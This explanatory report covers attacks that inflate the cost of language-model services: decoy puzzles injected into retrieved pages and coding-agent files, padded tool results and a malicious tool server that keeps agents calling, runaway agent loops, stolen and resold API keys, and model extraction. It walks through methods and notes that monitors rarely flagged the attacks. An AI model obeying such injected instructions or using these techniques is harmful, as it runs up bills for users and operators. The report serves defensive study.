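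The researchers avoided the wait by training a small predictor. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds to estimate how long a model's reasoning would be, using the model's internal state just after it reads a puzzle. The estimates were rough but good enough to rank puzzles. On a model the predictor had not been trained on, their correlation with the true length was about 0.56. The researchers also rewarded the attacking model for variety. Without that reward, it wrote nearly the same puzzle every time, and a provider could have saved work by reusing the cache.

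Seven open models, Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were tested on the puzzles. With prompts limited to 256 tokens, the ten models generated an average of 18,759 completion tokens (reasoning and answer combined), compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. By model, the count ranged from 2,688 for Kimi K2 to 30,924 for MiniMax-M2. Content filters caught few of the requests, which is unsurprising because a hostile puzzle looks much like any other puzzle.

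Liu and colleagues also report an amplification of 286.7. Amplification is the ratio of the work an attack causes to a baseline, which here is the length of the attacker's prompt. This figure comes from a separate run with a limit of 128 tokens, in which prompts averaging 60 tokens produced 17,096. The ratio was 103.7 in the run that produced 18,759 tokens.

Some of that amplification does not come from the attack. Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, scored 96.6 on the same measure and averaged 11,926 completion tokens. A model with no special training, simply asked for hard puzzles, wrote prompts that averaged 12,201 completion tokens. Training the attacker therefore added about half as much again. The result from simply asking is more worrying for someone running an application, because an attacker needs no skill to get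 most of the amplification.

In the researchers' server simulation, hostile prompts took 20.7% of the computing time when they made up 1% of requests, 48.3% at 5% and 64.3% at 10%. Two choices in the set-up make the harm look worse than it might be elsewhere. The simulated machine handled one request at a time, in order of arrival, while commercial services handle many at once. The ordinary users also asked only simple factual questions, so their requests used little computing time.

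### Hiding the work or sending it directly

ReasoningBomb requires the attacker to have access to the model, for example through a flat-rate subscription, but the attack in *OverThink* does not. Kumar and colleagues put a decoy problem into a web page or document that an application might retrieve. When an innocent user asks a question and the application fetches the page, the model works through the decoy before answering. This is a form of prompt injection, but the answer usually stays correct, so the user has no reason to complain. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o1 used 7,440 reasoning tokens instead of about 160, a 46-fold increase, and still answered every question correctly.

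The multiplier depends heavily on how easy the questions were. On a second set, o1's use of reasoning tokens rose only 13-fold, from about 570 to 7,150, although the decoy added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases.

Kumar and colleagues also found that problems people consider hard are not always the best decoys. Three early reasoning models averaged 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,080 on Sudoku puzzles. They suspect that long reasoning requires many small steps the model can check, because each failed check makes the model try again. A similar effect may explain why Bai and colleagues found that human ratings of difficulty predict token use poorly.

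In *ThinkTrap*, the attacker sends prompts directly and knows nothing about the model except how long its responses are. Li and colleagues started with short strings of tokens, measured the response to each, and used a search program to keep adjusting the strings to produce longer output. On DeepSeek R1, a successful search used about 10,000 tokens and cost roughly two cents. Prompts made for one model worked poorly on unrelated ones, where most responses stayed under 800 tokens. An attacker would have to repeat the search for each new model, but the low cost means this would do little to deter them.

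The shop is vulnerable to both methods. Requiring customers to log in and limiting how many messages they send would slow down anyone using ThinkTrap. These measures would not stop a decoy in a product review or delivery note, because an innocent customer's question triggers it.

The published ratios are not comparable, since each has its own baseline.

| Study | Reported result | Work measured | Baseline |
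|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 286.7 times | Reasoning and answer tokens | Tokens in the attacker's prompt |
| Kumar and colleagues | Up to 46 times | Reasoning tokens | Reasoning tokens for the same questions without a decoy |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 26.1 times | Longest response | Longest response to the unaltered problems |
| Li and colleagues | Share of a maximum | Output tokens | A limit of 4,096 tokens per response |

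A high ratio does not mean that a service will fail, because failure also depends on spare capacity, existing limits, and how far users share resources, as Gu and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues crashed only machines they had permission to test, and sent commercial services only a few trial queries.

### Do the attacks work on newer models?

Most of these figures come from commercial models that now have successors, including o1; the Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models that Liu and colleagues tested; and the o3 and Gemini 2.5 models in the other studies. Research is slow to adopt newer models. For example, *Chatter Attack* (November 2026) still relies on three open models from 2025.

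Kumar and colleagues also tested newer models, up to Claude Fable 5 from June 2026. Under attack, Fable 5 generated about 3,900 tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, which may be right, but the comparison does not account for how much each model reasons without an attack. At the $50 per million tokens they give for Fable 5, one poisoned lookup would cost about 20 cents. They also hid decoys in the files that coding agents read. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in OpenAI's Codex and 12.7 times in the open-source OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests.

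The strongest results on recent models come from *SMTrap* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which uses a conventional puzzle-solving program to find logic puzzles that require a lot of trial and error. An ordinary desktop computer can produce one in tens of seconds without running a language model. Across seven models, the puzzles led to more than twice the average output of the best earlier attack. In tests of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's website, a single puzzle could keep a model reasoning for dozens of minutes. A defence based on tools cut token use by about 90%, presumably because ordinary software can solve such puzzles with little computation. Neither study covers the flagship models released later in 2026, but nothing in the results up to the summer suggests that the problem was going away.

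### What an output cap saves, and what it costs

The simplest defence is to lower L_cap. Suppose a normal answer takes 2,000 tokens, a hostile one takes 32,000, and one request in ten is hostile. Of every ten requests, the nine normal ones generate 18,000 tokens and the hostile one generates 32,000, so the attacker accounts for

32,000 / (18,000 + 32,000) = 64%

of all generated tokens. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the normal answers are unaffected and the attacker's share falls to

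8,000 / (18,000 + 8,000) = 31%

The total falls from 50,000 tokens to 26,000, so the cap also saves nearly half the cost of generation.

In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, an 8,000-token cap left the attacker with 43.0% of the computing time, well above the 31% calculated above. The difference is probably due to shorter normal answers in their simulation. The same calculation also gives 43% if normal answers take 1,158 tokens, the average for their simple questions. When normal answers are shorter, the cap has to be lower to give the same protection.

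An 8,000-token cap would also cut off many legitimate attempts at hard problems. Responses to the AIME problems averaged more than 8,000 tokens on seven of the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested. Because a model reasons before it answers, a response cut off at 8,000 tokens may contain no answer. The application's owner still pays for those tokens, and the customer may well try again. The cap might rarely affect GPT-5, which averaged 2,222 tokens on these problems, but it would cut off many responses from DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 18,136.

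On a weak server, even a severe cap may not be enough. The four-card machine in Li and colleagues' experiment slowed noticeably with a cap of 256 tokens and stayed stable only at 128, which they consider too short to be useful. On a larger server, they tried pausing each response after 1,024 tokens and sending it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running during an attack by one user but delayed anyone with a long legitimate task. They warn that several attackers at once could still congest the queue.

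The shop can easily choose a cap. Its reply about the parcel took 60 tokens, so a cap of 1,000 would leave room for a little reasoning and hardly ever affect a customer. The cap has to include reasoning tokens, because a limit on the visible answer alone would leave the reasoning, which uses the most computing, unlimited. A company selling a maths tutor would have to set a far higher cap and accept more risk. Either cap applies to a single response, so if an assistant calls the model again after each tool result, only a quota or budget can limit the total.

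## Why do costs grow faster when a model uses tools?

The shop's cap of 1,000 tokens per response applies separately to each call its assistant makes, so ten calls allow up to 10,000 tokens and a hundred allow up to 100,000. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a cap of M tokens and n calls, the model can write up to nM tokens in total.

The cap has even less effect on how much input the model processes. Each call resends the conversation so far, so in a long task, reprocessing that text can cost more than everything else combined.

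### How the input adds up

Let P be the number of tokens in the first call, which holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and the question. Let T be the number that each round adds, made up of the model's tool request and the tool's result. The first call reads P tokens, the second reads P + T, the third reads P + 2T, and call number N reads P + (N − 1)T. The sum over all N calls is

NP + T(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = NP + N(N − 1)T/2

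For the question about order 4417, P = 1,000 and T = 250, so two calls use 2 × 1,000 + 250 = 2,250 input tokens, which matches the earlier count.

In a longer task with P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, the model reads 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens over ten calls and 200,000 + 4,950,000 = 5.15 million over a hundred. With ten times as many calls, it reads about 79 times as many tokens.

The first term of the formula grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. The two are equal when N = 1 + 2P/T, which is five calls in this example. The second term adds little to the input cost of an assistant that makes one or two lookups, but it makes up nearly all of the input cost of an agent that works through dozens of steps.

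### What the rereading costs

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) calculates costs from July 2026 list prices. Its figures work out at $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model. The table applies that price to the example and excludes output costs.

| Calls | Input tokens | Cost at full price | Cost if repeated text is 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.20 | $0.05 |
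| 20 | 230,000 | $0.69 | $0.13 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | $3.98 | $0.54 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $15.45 | $1.82 |

The last column shows the effect of caching, a discount that providers often give when a call begins with text they have already processed. They then charge full price only for new text, which totals P + (N − 1)T tokens over N calls. In the hundred-call run, 101,000 tokens are new and the other 5.05 million are repeats. The column assumes a 90% discount, though discounts vary, and ignores any charge for storing the text.

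Caching on these terms cuts the largest bill by 88%, but going from ten calls to a hundred still multiplies the cost by 37. The discount also depends on the start of the context staying the same, so a host that inserts the current time at the top of every prompt would lose most of the discount.

The choice of model affects the cost even more. Without caching, the hundred-call run would cost $0.72 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, at the $0.14 per million input tokens that Dong and colleagues' figures imply. It would cost $309 on GPT-5.5 Pro, at the $60 per million that Kumar and colleagues give.

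### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that every round adds the same amount and that the host keeps everything, but real tool results vary greatly in size. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a catalogue of overspending by agents, includes a case in which one image, encoded as text, overflowed the context 31-fold.

The context window also limits how many tokens each call can read. By its hundredth call, the example agent is reading 101,000 tokens at a time, which many current models can accept, but the window eventually fills up. The host then has to stop, drop old messages, or replace them with a summary (compaction). If the agent continues, the total grows linearly but steeply, because each call may read nearly a full window.

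A host could trim tool results much earlier, but the agent may need them. The maintainers of smolagents, an open-source agent framework, decided not to shorten the record of past steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors" (quoted in Khan). An agent that has lost a result may also fetch it again, which adds a call.

### Padding a tool's results

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who exploits this growth. The attacker controls the responses of one remote service that the application already uses, such as a document search, but not the user's request, the host or the provider key. The poisoned service returns a believable page padded with useless text, which increases T, and a note that more matches follow on page two, which increases N.

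A small test with GPT-5.5 shows the mechanism. The agent had to read three pages of search results and report what it found. In one session, the researchers added about 400 tokens of padding to the first page only. Each of the three later calls still included about 404 extra tokens, although the later pages had no padding. In another session, they padded every page, and the extra tokens per call rose from 404 to 812 to 1,214. The agent gave the right answer each time.

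The main experiment had 243 runs, some attacked and some harmless, across six model families. The researchers could calculate costs for 69 attack sessions and nine harmless ones. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive harmless one. The median attack session cost about $0.72, so a thousand sessions at that cost would total about $720.

Those two maximums overstate the attack's effect because the harmless runs had a different task. In separate tests where attacked and harmless sessions both finished the job in four turns, the attacked sessions cost 0.88 to 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones. Padding alone does little in a short session, and the large bills came from keeping the agent working.

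The results for Llama 3.3 support this. The bluntest attack padded every result heavily from the start, and all nine runs ended within two turns. Cumulative input averaged 22.6 times the input of the first call. A subtler version began with small results and enlarged them once the task was under way, and cumulative input averaged 385.7 times that of the first call. Across all the models, attacks that lasted more turns generally led to more rereading.

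Zhang, Xia and colleagues also reran a set of tasks under different rules for keeping old results. Sessions cost 21% to 36% more, on average, when the host kept the full text than when it deleted or condensed it. This increase is smaller than the dollar maximums suggest, and is probably a better guide to the cost of keeping results in sessions of ordinary length. The paper also tests several defences that limit consumption.

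### Making the agent write or repeat steps

The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* uses a malicious Model Context Protocol tool server. The server's instructions require the model to send a long list of numbers with each request, supposedly for calibration. The server acknowledges each list, requires another, and returns the real result only after the last one. If the model abbreviates a list, it has to send it again.

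Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulated agent and used an automated search to refine the server's wording. The average output per question ranged from 57,255 to 90,298 tokens across the models and two sets of tasks. Each response had a cap of 16,384 tokens, so even the lowest average was about three and a half times the cap. Llama 3.3 still completed 96.2% of one set of tasks under attack, compared with 98.1% normally. Monitoring models flagged fewer than 3% of the conversations, because the lists looked like part of a legitimate procedure and contained nothing harmful.

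Dong and colleagues tested a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions and code. The attack used a skill called Clawdrain, which contains a hidden counting procedure. Because the agent had access to a command line, models wrote short scripts to generate the numbers instead of writing out up to 2,000 of them at every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote more than 1,273 tokens in total.

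The cost still rose because the model reread the history at every step. Gemini's input grew from 13,337 tokens for a normal request to 218,697 in the most demanding version. About 91% of the input came from the cache in both cases, so caching would have reduced the increase but not eliminated it. The most expensive run, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about $1.01, compared with $0.19 for a normal request, and did not return the expected result.

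OpenClaw also places the instructions of every enabled skill in every call, whether or not the agent uses the skill. A bloated skill therefore increases P, and the user pays for the excess N times.

The OpenClaw results suggest that Zhou and colleagues' attack would be weaker against agents that can write and run code. It should remain a threat to simpler assistants like the shop's, which have no command line and would have to write the numbers out.

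### Three ratios that measure different things

The headline results of these papers are 14,293 times, 658 times and, in Clawdrain's original version, six to seven times. These ratios don't show the attacks' relative power because, as with the attacks on single requests, each has its own baseline. The second also counts output, while the others count input.

In the worked example, a normal run takes ten calls, an attack extends it to a hundred, and the model writes 50 tokens per call. The last column gives that attack's score on each paper's measure.

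| Study | Reported ratio | How it is calculated | Score of the hundred-call run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Up to 14,293 | All input in a session, divided by the input of its first call | 2,575 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 658 | Output under attack, divided by output without it | 10 |
| Dong and colleagues | 2.74 to 16.40 | All input under attack, divided by all input for a normal request | 79 |

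The first measure gives high scores to any long session that starts from a short prompt. An agent that legitimately needed a hundred calls would also score 2,575, and one of the harmless runs in *Persistent Billable State* reached 208.7. The score reflects all rereading, whether or not an attacker caused it.

A low baseline also explains the ratio of 658. On one set of tasks, Mistral Large normally wrote only 87 tokens per question but wrote 57,255 under attack, the smallest total of any model in the study. On the same tasks, Seed-32B wrote 90,298 tokens under attack, but its ratio was only 95 because it normally wrote 950. An operator estimating a possible loss should therefore use the token totals and ignore the ratios.

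The range for Clawdrain comes from a revised version of the paper, which added DeepSeek and Claude models. The earlier figure of six to seven times was based on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed below three times throughout.

### Searching agents for exhaustible resources

All three attacks require someone to build a malicious tool or take control of an existing one. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the agents themselves. Their tool, AgentDoS, uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to see which make it misbehave. AgentDoS steers the inputs towards code that consumes resources. According to Zhang, Xia and colleagues, it found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

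Luo and colleagues blame the vulnerabilities on a lack of comprehensive control over the resources that agents use. They study denial of service in general, and an agent that downloads files can fill a disk or tie up a network connection as well as spend tokens, so not all of the 36 vulnerabilities increase the model bill. Twenty agents are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but finding it in 16 of them suggests that many developers had not considered it.

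### Loops with no attacker

An agent can also raise N on its own. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 open-source agent projects for "infinite agentic loops", paths on which an agent can keep calling models or tools with nothing that reliably stops it. Their scanner reported 74 candidates, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

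Unlimited retries after errors were the largest group, with 17 cases. In a project called LiteRAG, the code requests a plan from the model and tries to convert it into a structured form. If the conversion fails, the code discards the error and requests another plan, with no limit on attempts. If the model kept making the same formatting mistake, the loop would never end.

Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls. The program Bisheng uses the basic loop from Anthropic's guide for web searches, with no limit added, so the loop ends only when the model stops requesting searches. A sample assistant published by NVIDIA has a related fault. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit on the number of retries. Each added message makes the next attempt slightly more expensive.

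Popular agent frameworks offer limits on the number of steps, but developers can leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. Suppose one agent writes a report and a second agent reviews it. The developer limits the writer to ten calls per draft but sets no limit on how often the reviewer can reject a draft. The total number of calls can then grow indefinitely, even though each draft stays within its limit.

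The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those searched, which is somewhat reassuring. But the scanner covered only Python code built on eight frameworks, and a comparison with other methods found seven loops it had missed. It also could not detect an agent that keeps taking new steps without making progress. More importantly, Hou and colleagues checked whether a loop must end, but not how many tokens it could use before then. A loop limited to a hundred calls passes their test, yet it can still use the 5.15 million tokens in the example.

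The study also did not measure actual losses. The researchers read the agents' code without running it, so they established that these loops could happen, but many may never have occurred in real use.

### Agents that call other agents

Conversations between agents accounted for 14 of the 68 cases. Each agent reads the shared conversation and adds a message, which the others then read. The formula for tool results applies too, with the agents' messages in place of T. If the code sets no limit on turns, the conversation ends only when an agent produces a message the host recognises as closing it.

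Delegation can multiply the work even faster. If one agent hands parts of a task to three others, and each of those does the same, there are 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents. One more level brings the total to 40. Each agent has its own context, which starts with its instructions and grows with every call.

A shared budget may not limit spending if several agents run at the same time. They can all check the remaining balance before any of them has recorded its spending, then together spend more than is left. Khan reproduced this error in a small Python program, which went over budget in all 30 trials. A version that made the agents take turns updating the balance never went over budget.

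Some work continues after the conversation ends. In their survey of resource threats, Zhang and colleagues note that agents that control a computer may start background processes with no clear stopping condition. A limit on model calls would not stop these processes if they no longer need the model.

### What accidents have cost

The evidence for particular bills is weaker than the evidence that loops exist. Khan collected 63 reports of accidental overspending from 2023 to April 2026 from public GitHub discussions where developers report software faults. Some give an amount, but it is usually the user's own figure, with no published invoice to support it.

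One user of Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic released in 2025, reported spending $235 in four days. The cause was a loop in compaction, the feature that normally keeps the context small. The largest loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, which a user of Danswer, an open-source tool for searching company documents, reported as unintended spending. Both are far below the $50,000 in the ledger case, which an incident-response firm reported.

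According to another report, Mastra, a framework for building agents, has a component that observes an agent's work, and this component sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call. At $3 per million tokens, a call of that size would cost $6.

The full catalogue has 110 entries, including 47 related cases that Khan added, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, and 11 entries concern delegation. These counts are only a rough guide because Khan and a second reader, working separately, agreed well on whether an entry described a real incident but only moderately on its cause. The catalogue also cannot be used to estimate how often agents overspend, since Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs.

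Developers often fixed these faults quickly after learning of them. They fixed the $235 loop two days after it was reported. Khan found no case in which developers fixed a fault before it had cost any user money, but the cases came from complaints, which would rarely include faults caught during testing.

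## What can attackers do with stolen keys or mass querying?

The puzzles and poisoned tools described so far make individual requests expensive. A thief with a company's key doesn't need them, because enough ordinary requests run up the same bill.

A thief who copies the online shop's key bypasses the shop's host, so the 1,000-token cap and the ten-call limit in the host's code do not limit the thief. Security companies call this theft of model access LLMjacking. People can also copy a model by mass querying it, even with a key they pay for themselves.

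### How keys leak

A key works much like a password. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from a lawsuit against a group accused of reselling access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, describes an Azure key as a random string of 52 characters. Anyone who has the string and the address of the customer's service can send requests as that customer. Developers sometimes leave keys in source code they publish, and thieves run programs that search public code for them. They also steal keys in data breaches.

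Some leaks are harder to notice. In *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a developer explains that the tool used to build a small web app had put a Gemini key into the JavaScript that every visitor's browser downloads. An automated scanner extracted the key, and the charges reached about $2,200. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for the security company Sysdig, describes a 2024 case in which attackers broke into a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and took cloud credentials from it.

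Other attackers don't need a key, because organisations that run models on their own machines sometimes connect them to the internet without requiring a login. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) found attackers looking for such machines through Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected devices. Attackers began trying to use a machine within hours of it appearing in the results.

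### From a stolen key to a cheap subscription

A thief first has to find out what a key can do, preferably without alerting its owner. The attackers in Brucato's case requested a response with a maximum length of −1 tokens. That length is invalid, so the request always fails, but an error about the length means that the key can use the model, while "access denied" means that it can't. The attackers' script could check credentials for ten AI services this way, and it also checked whether the owner was recording prompts.

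Sellers can then pool the working keys behind a reverse proxy, a server that adds one of the stolen keys to each buyer's request, forwards it to the provider and returns the answer. Buyers never see the keys, so the seller can replace one that stops working without telling them. The proxy software in Brucato's case was an open-source project. Its documentation says it won't use any Amazon key with prompt logging turned on, for the sake of "privacy", so those keys would be less useful to the seller.

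Cohen and Fogel traced this trade to a marketplace called silver.inc, which offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. At those discounts, a dollar's worth of tokens earns the seller 40 to 60 cents and costs the victim the full dollar. When access is resold at a flat rate, buyers have no financial reason to limit their use. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a service called Jet Night that sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

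People buy stolen access partly for its price, but some also have no legal way to buy it. According to Sysdig, customers include people whom a provider has banned and organisations in countries under sanctions.

The size of the trade is much less certain than its methods. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, and their evidence comes from decoy servers the company set up to attract attackers. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. These sessions are evidence of persistent attempts, but they can't be used to measure victims' losses because a decoy has no real customers or bill. The researchers also saw a separate group probing Model Context Protocol servers, which accounted for 60% of the attack traffic by late January, so it is unclear how many of the 35,000 sessions were connected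 to silver.inc.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit gives the most detailed public account of one resale network, though its claims are allegations. In July 2024 the company noticed that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images. It sued ten unidentified people that December, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and labeled the network Storm-2139.

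Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. The main tool, an image generator called de3u, sent each request through a reverse proxy holding stolen keys and was designed to stop Azure from rewriting prompts to make them safer. Users produced thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. Running up a bill was incidental to using the service under a customer's name, which meant that any investigation of the images would have led first to that customer.

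Microsoft's blog post says the group collected keys from public sources, but the complaint says it is not known exactly how the group obtained them all. The complaint puts Microsoft's loss at "at least $5,000", which is the minimum for a claim under the US computer fraud law the company relied on. Microsoft says its costs were well above that, so the figure doesn't indicate the size of the theft.

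### A worst case from 2024, and the bills since

Brucato's article made LLMjacking widely known partly through an estimate that one compromised account could cost its owner more than $46,000 a day. Nobody received such a bill. Brucato multiplied the limits on an Amazon account by the price of Claude 2, then an Anthropic model. Amazon allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and the average of the input and output prices was $0.016 per thousand tokens. For an attacker using the full allowance in four regions all day, the cost is

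500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

The average price is based on equal numbers of input and output tokens. If only a tenth of the tokens were output, the price would fall to $0.0096 per thousand tokens and the daily total to $27,648. By September 2024, Sysdig had raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. It had also seen attackers use stolen credentials to switch on models that the owner had never enabled, so an organisation that doesn't use AI could still be billed for it.

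Actual charges have since exceeded the first estimate, which works out at $1,920 an hour. In *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours*, a South Korean startup reported charges of more than $67,000, or about $3,500 an hour. In *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, another customer reported a rate of more than €4,000 an hour. Google's threat analysts have warned of charges above $100,000 in a day and put the worst cases at $1 million in total, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026). Google's figures are for charges rather than theoretical limits, but not every charge becomes a loss, because a provider may later cancel it.

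### When a public key became a secret one

Many of the 2026 bills trace back to Google's advice to developers, given for more than a decade, that keys for services such as Maps were not secrets. A website that shows a map has to include the key in its public code, where any visitor can read it. The key identified the project to charge, and map requests were of little use to a thief.

Google's Gemini models accept keys in the same format. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how an old map key could become a key to Gemini:

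1. A developer creates a key for Maps and publishes it on a website, as Google instructs. By default, the key works for every service that the project has enabled.
2. Years later, someone on the same project enables Gemini, perhaps to try out an idea.
3. The published key now works for Gemini too, and Google sends no warning.

Leon's employer, Truffle Security, makes a tool that finds leaked keys. The company searched a public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working Google keys with this problem. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. The archive covers only part of the web, so the true number was probably higher. A thief could also read any files the owner had uploaded to Gemini.

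When Truffle Security reported the problem in November 2025, Google first replied that the system was working as intended. It reclassified the report as a bug in December, after seeing examples from its own websites, and began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. Customers who received Google's notice said a general fix would follow on 19 June 2026, when Gemini would stop accepting unrestricted keys.

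*Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) describes an attack on a family tyre shop in Brazil, which Lúcio, who runs the shop's website, reconstructed from Google's logs. The shop had published a Maps key in 2021. In December 2025, Lúcio enabled Gemini to build a small program for classifying tyres. On 8 and 9 June, someone tested the old key with a single call each day. On 10 June, the attacker tested it with 104 calls, and three hours later sent about 594,000 calls in two hours.

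The shop normally paid Google about $44 a month. During the attack, Google's billing system charged the family's card 2,000 Brazilian reais, then 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 within 31 minutes, raising its billing threshold each time. The charges stopped when the card reached its limit. Lúcio received an automated warning two hours after the attack, and the usage took about ten hours to appear in the billing data. When another forum user asked whether the shop should have limited requests in its application, Lúcio replied that this would have done nothing because none of the calls went through the application.

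A provider's limit can also be too loose. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a customer reports that someone made over a billion requests with a stolen key. Google's systems refused 99% of them, and the remaining 1% still cost $6,909.

### Who paid

The account holder is liable first, as with any pay-per-token usage. Microsoft's customer agreement, which the complaint quotes, makes the customer responsible for controlling access to the service. Google's support staff told the customer with the $6,909 bill that use generally counts as "valid usage" unless a direct error by Google caused it. Customers with old Maps keys argue that the error was Google's. Their case is strong because they had followed Google's published advice.

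Victims who asked Google to cancel the charges have had mixed results. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports on a three-person team in Mexico. The founder of Sunja Labs, an Indian education startup, described its bill in the tyre shop's thread. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes a bill caused by a Maps key from 2018 for a project that was never used.

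| Account holder | Reported charge | Outcome at last report |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers in Mexico | About $82,000 in two days | Google had offered no reduction |
| Sunja Labs, India | About $80,000 in a few hours | Google cancelled 75%, leaving about $20,000 |
| Startup in South Korea | Over $67,000 in 19 hours | First dispute rejected, second under way |
| Owner of the unused 2018 key | $19,522 | Google approved a full adjustment but had not processed it weeks later |
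| Tyre shop in Brazil | About $14,000 in two hours | Still in dispute, with interest building up on the card |

The victims reported the amounts themselves. People post on a forum mainly while a dispute is unresolved, so the table probably understates Google's willingness to reimburse them. Johnson (2026) interviewed two named customers for The Register article *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*. Google reimbursed both after the article appeared but did not change its policy of automatically raising customers' spending limits.

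Even a full refund can leave someone else out of pocket for months. The owner of the 2018 key had bought Google's services through a reseller. According to the owner, Google took the $19,000 from the reseller's credit line, and the reseller then demanded that the owner repay it in instalments.

Revoking a key quickly or restricting access doesn't always prevent large charges. TechRadar's *USD15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes a developer who revoked a key within minutes of a billing alert, but the alert relied on delayed data and the charges had already reached $15,400. The article also mentions a Japanese company that had about $128,000 in unauthorised use despite restricting which internet addresses could connect.

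A theft can also go unnoticed when the victim never receives a bill. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys in March and used a substantial amount of credit. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the credit was worth $600,000 and that nobody noticed for weeks. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so whoever supplied the credit presumably absorbed the cost. That cost was probably well below $600,000, because a provider loses the computing and any sales the theft displaced, not the list price.

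Spending caps can limit such losses. Before revoking a key, someone has to know who owns it and what will stop working without it, which is hard to find out for an eight-year-old project that nobody uses.

### Reading a model's last layer

An attacker who copies a model steals the result of its training rather than computing time. The provider may have spent years and a great deal of money on that training. It sells access to the model's answers but keeps the parameters secret, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

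In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which OWASP cites in its entry on unbounded consumption, that some parameters could be worked out from the outputs. At each step, a model condenses the context into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state, h. It multiplies them by a table of parameters, W, to get one score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

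scores = W × h

The model then converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. Every list of V scores is a mixture of the same d columns of W. Because V may be 50,000 or more while d is often only a few thousand, this leaves a pattern that an outsider can detect.

A toy model with four tokens and d = 2 shows how. Suppose three prompts produce these scores:

- Prompt A: (1, 0, 1, 2)
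- Prompt B: (0, 1, 1, −1)
- Prompt C: (2, 3, 5, 1)

The scores for C are exactly twice those for A plus three times those for B. If the scores for every further prompt are also a mixture of those for A and B, the attacker can conclude that d is 2. The attacker also learns from these scores which combinations of scores W can produce, and so recovers W up to an unknown change of coordinates. With a real model, the attacker sends more than d prompts and uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to count the independent patterns in the scores despite rounding errors.

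Commercial interfaces returned the logarithms of the probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers gave a large bonus to a few unlikely tokens at a time to bring them onto the list, then read their values and subtracted the bonus. Repeating this across the vocabulary produced the full set of scores.

The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also found the value of d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and OWASP advises developers to restrict the probabilities and the bonus setting. The attack revealed only one of many layers, which isn't enough to run a copy, but it showed that normal, paid queries can leak exact parameters of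 a secret model.

### Training a rival on the answers

An attacker can use distillation to build a working substitute for a model without obtaining its parameters. The attacker sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student may have a completely different internal design. Distillation needs only the text of the answers, so hiding the model's output probabilities doesn't prevent it.

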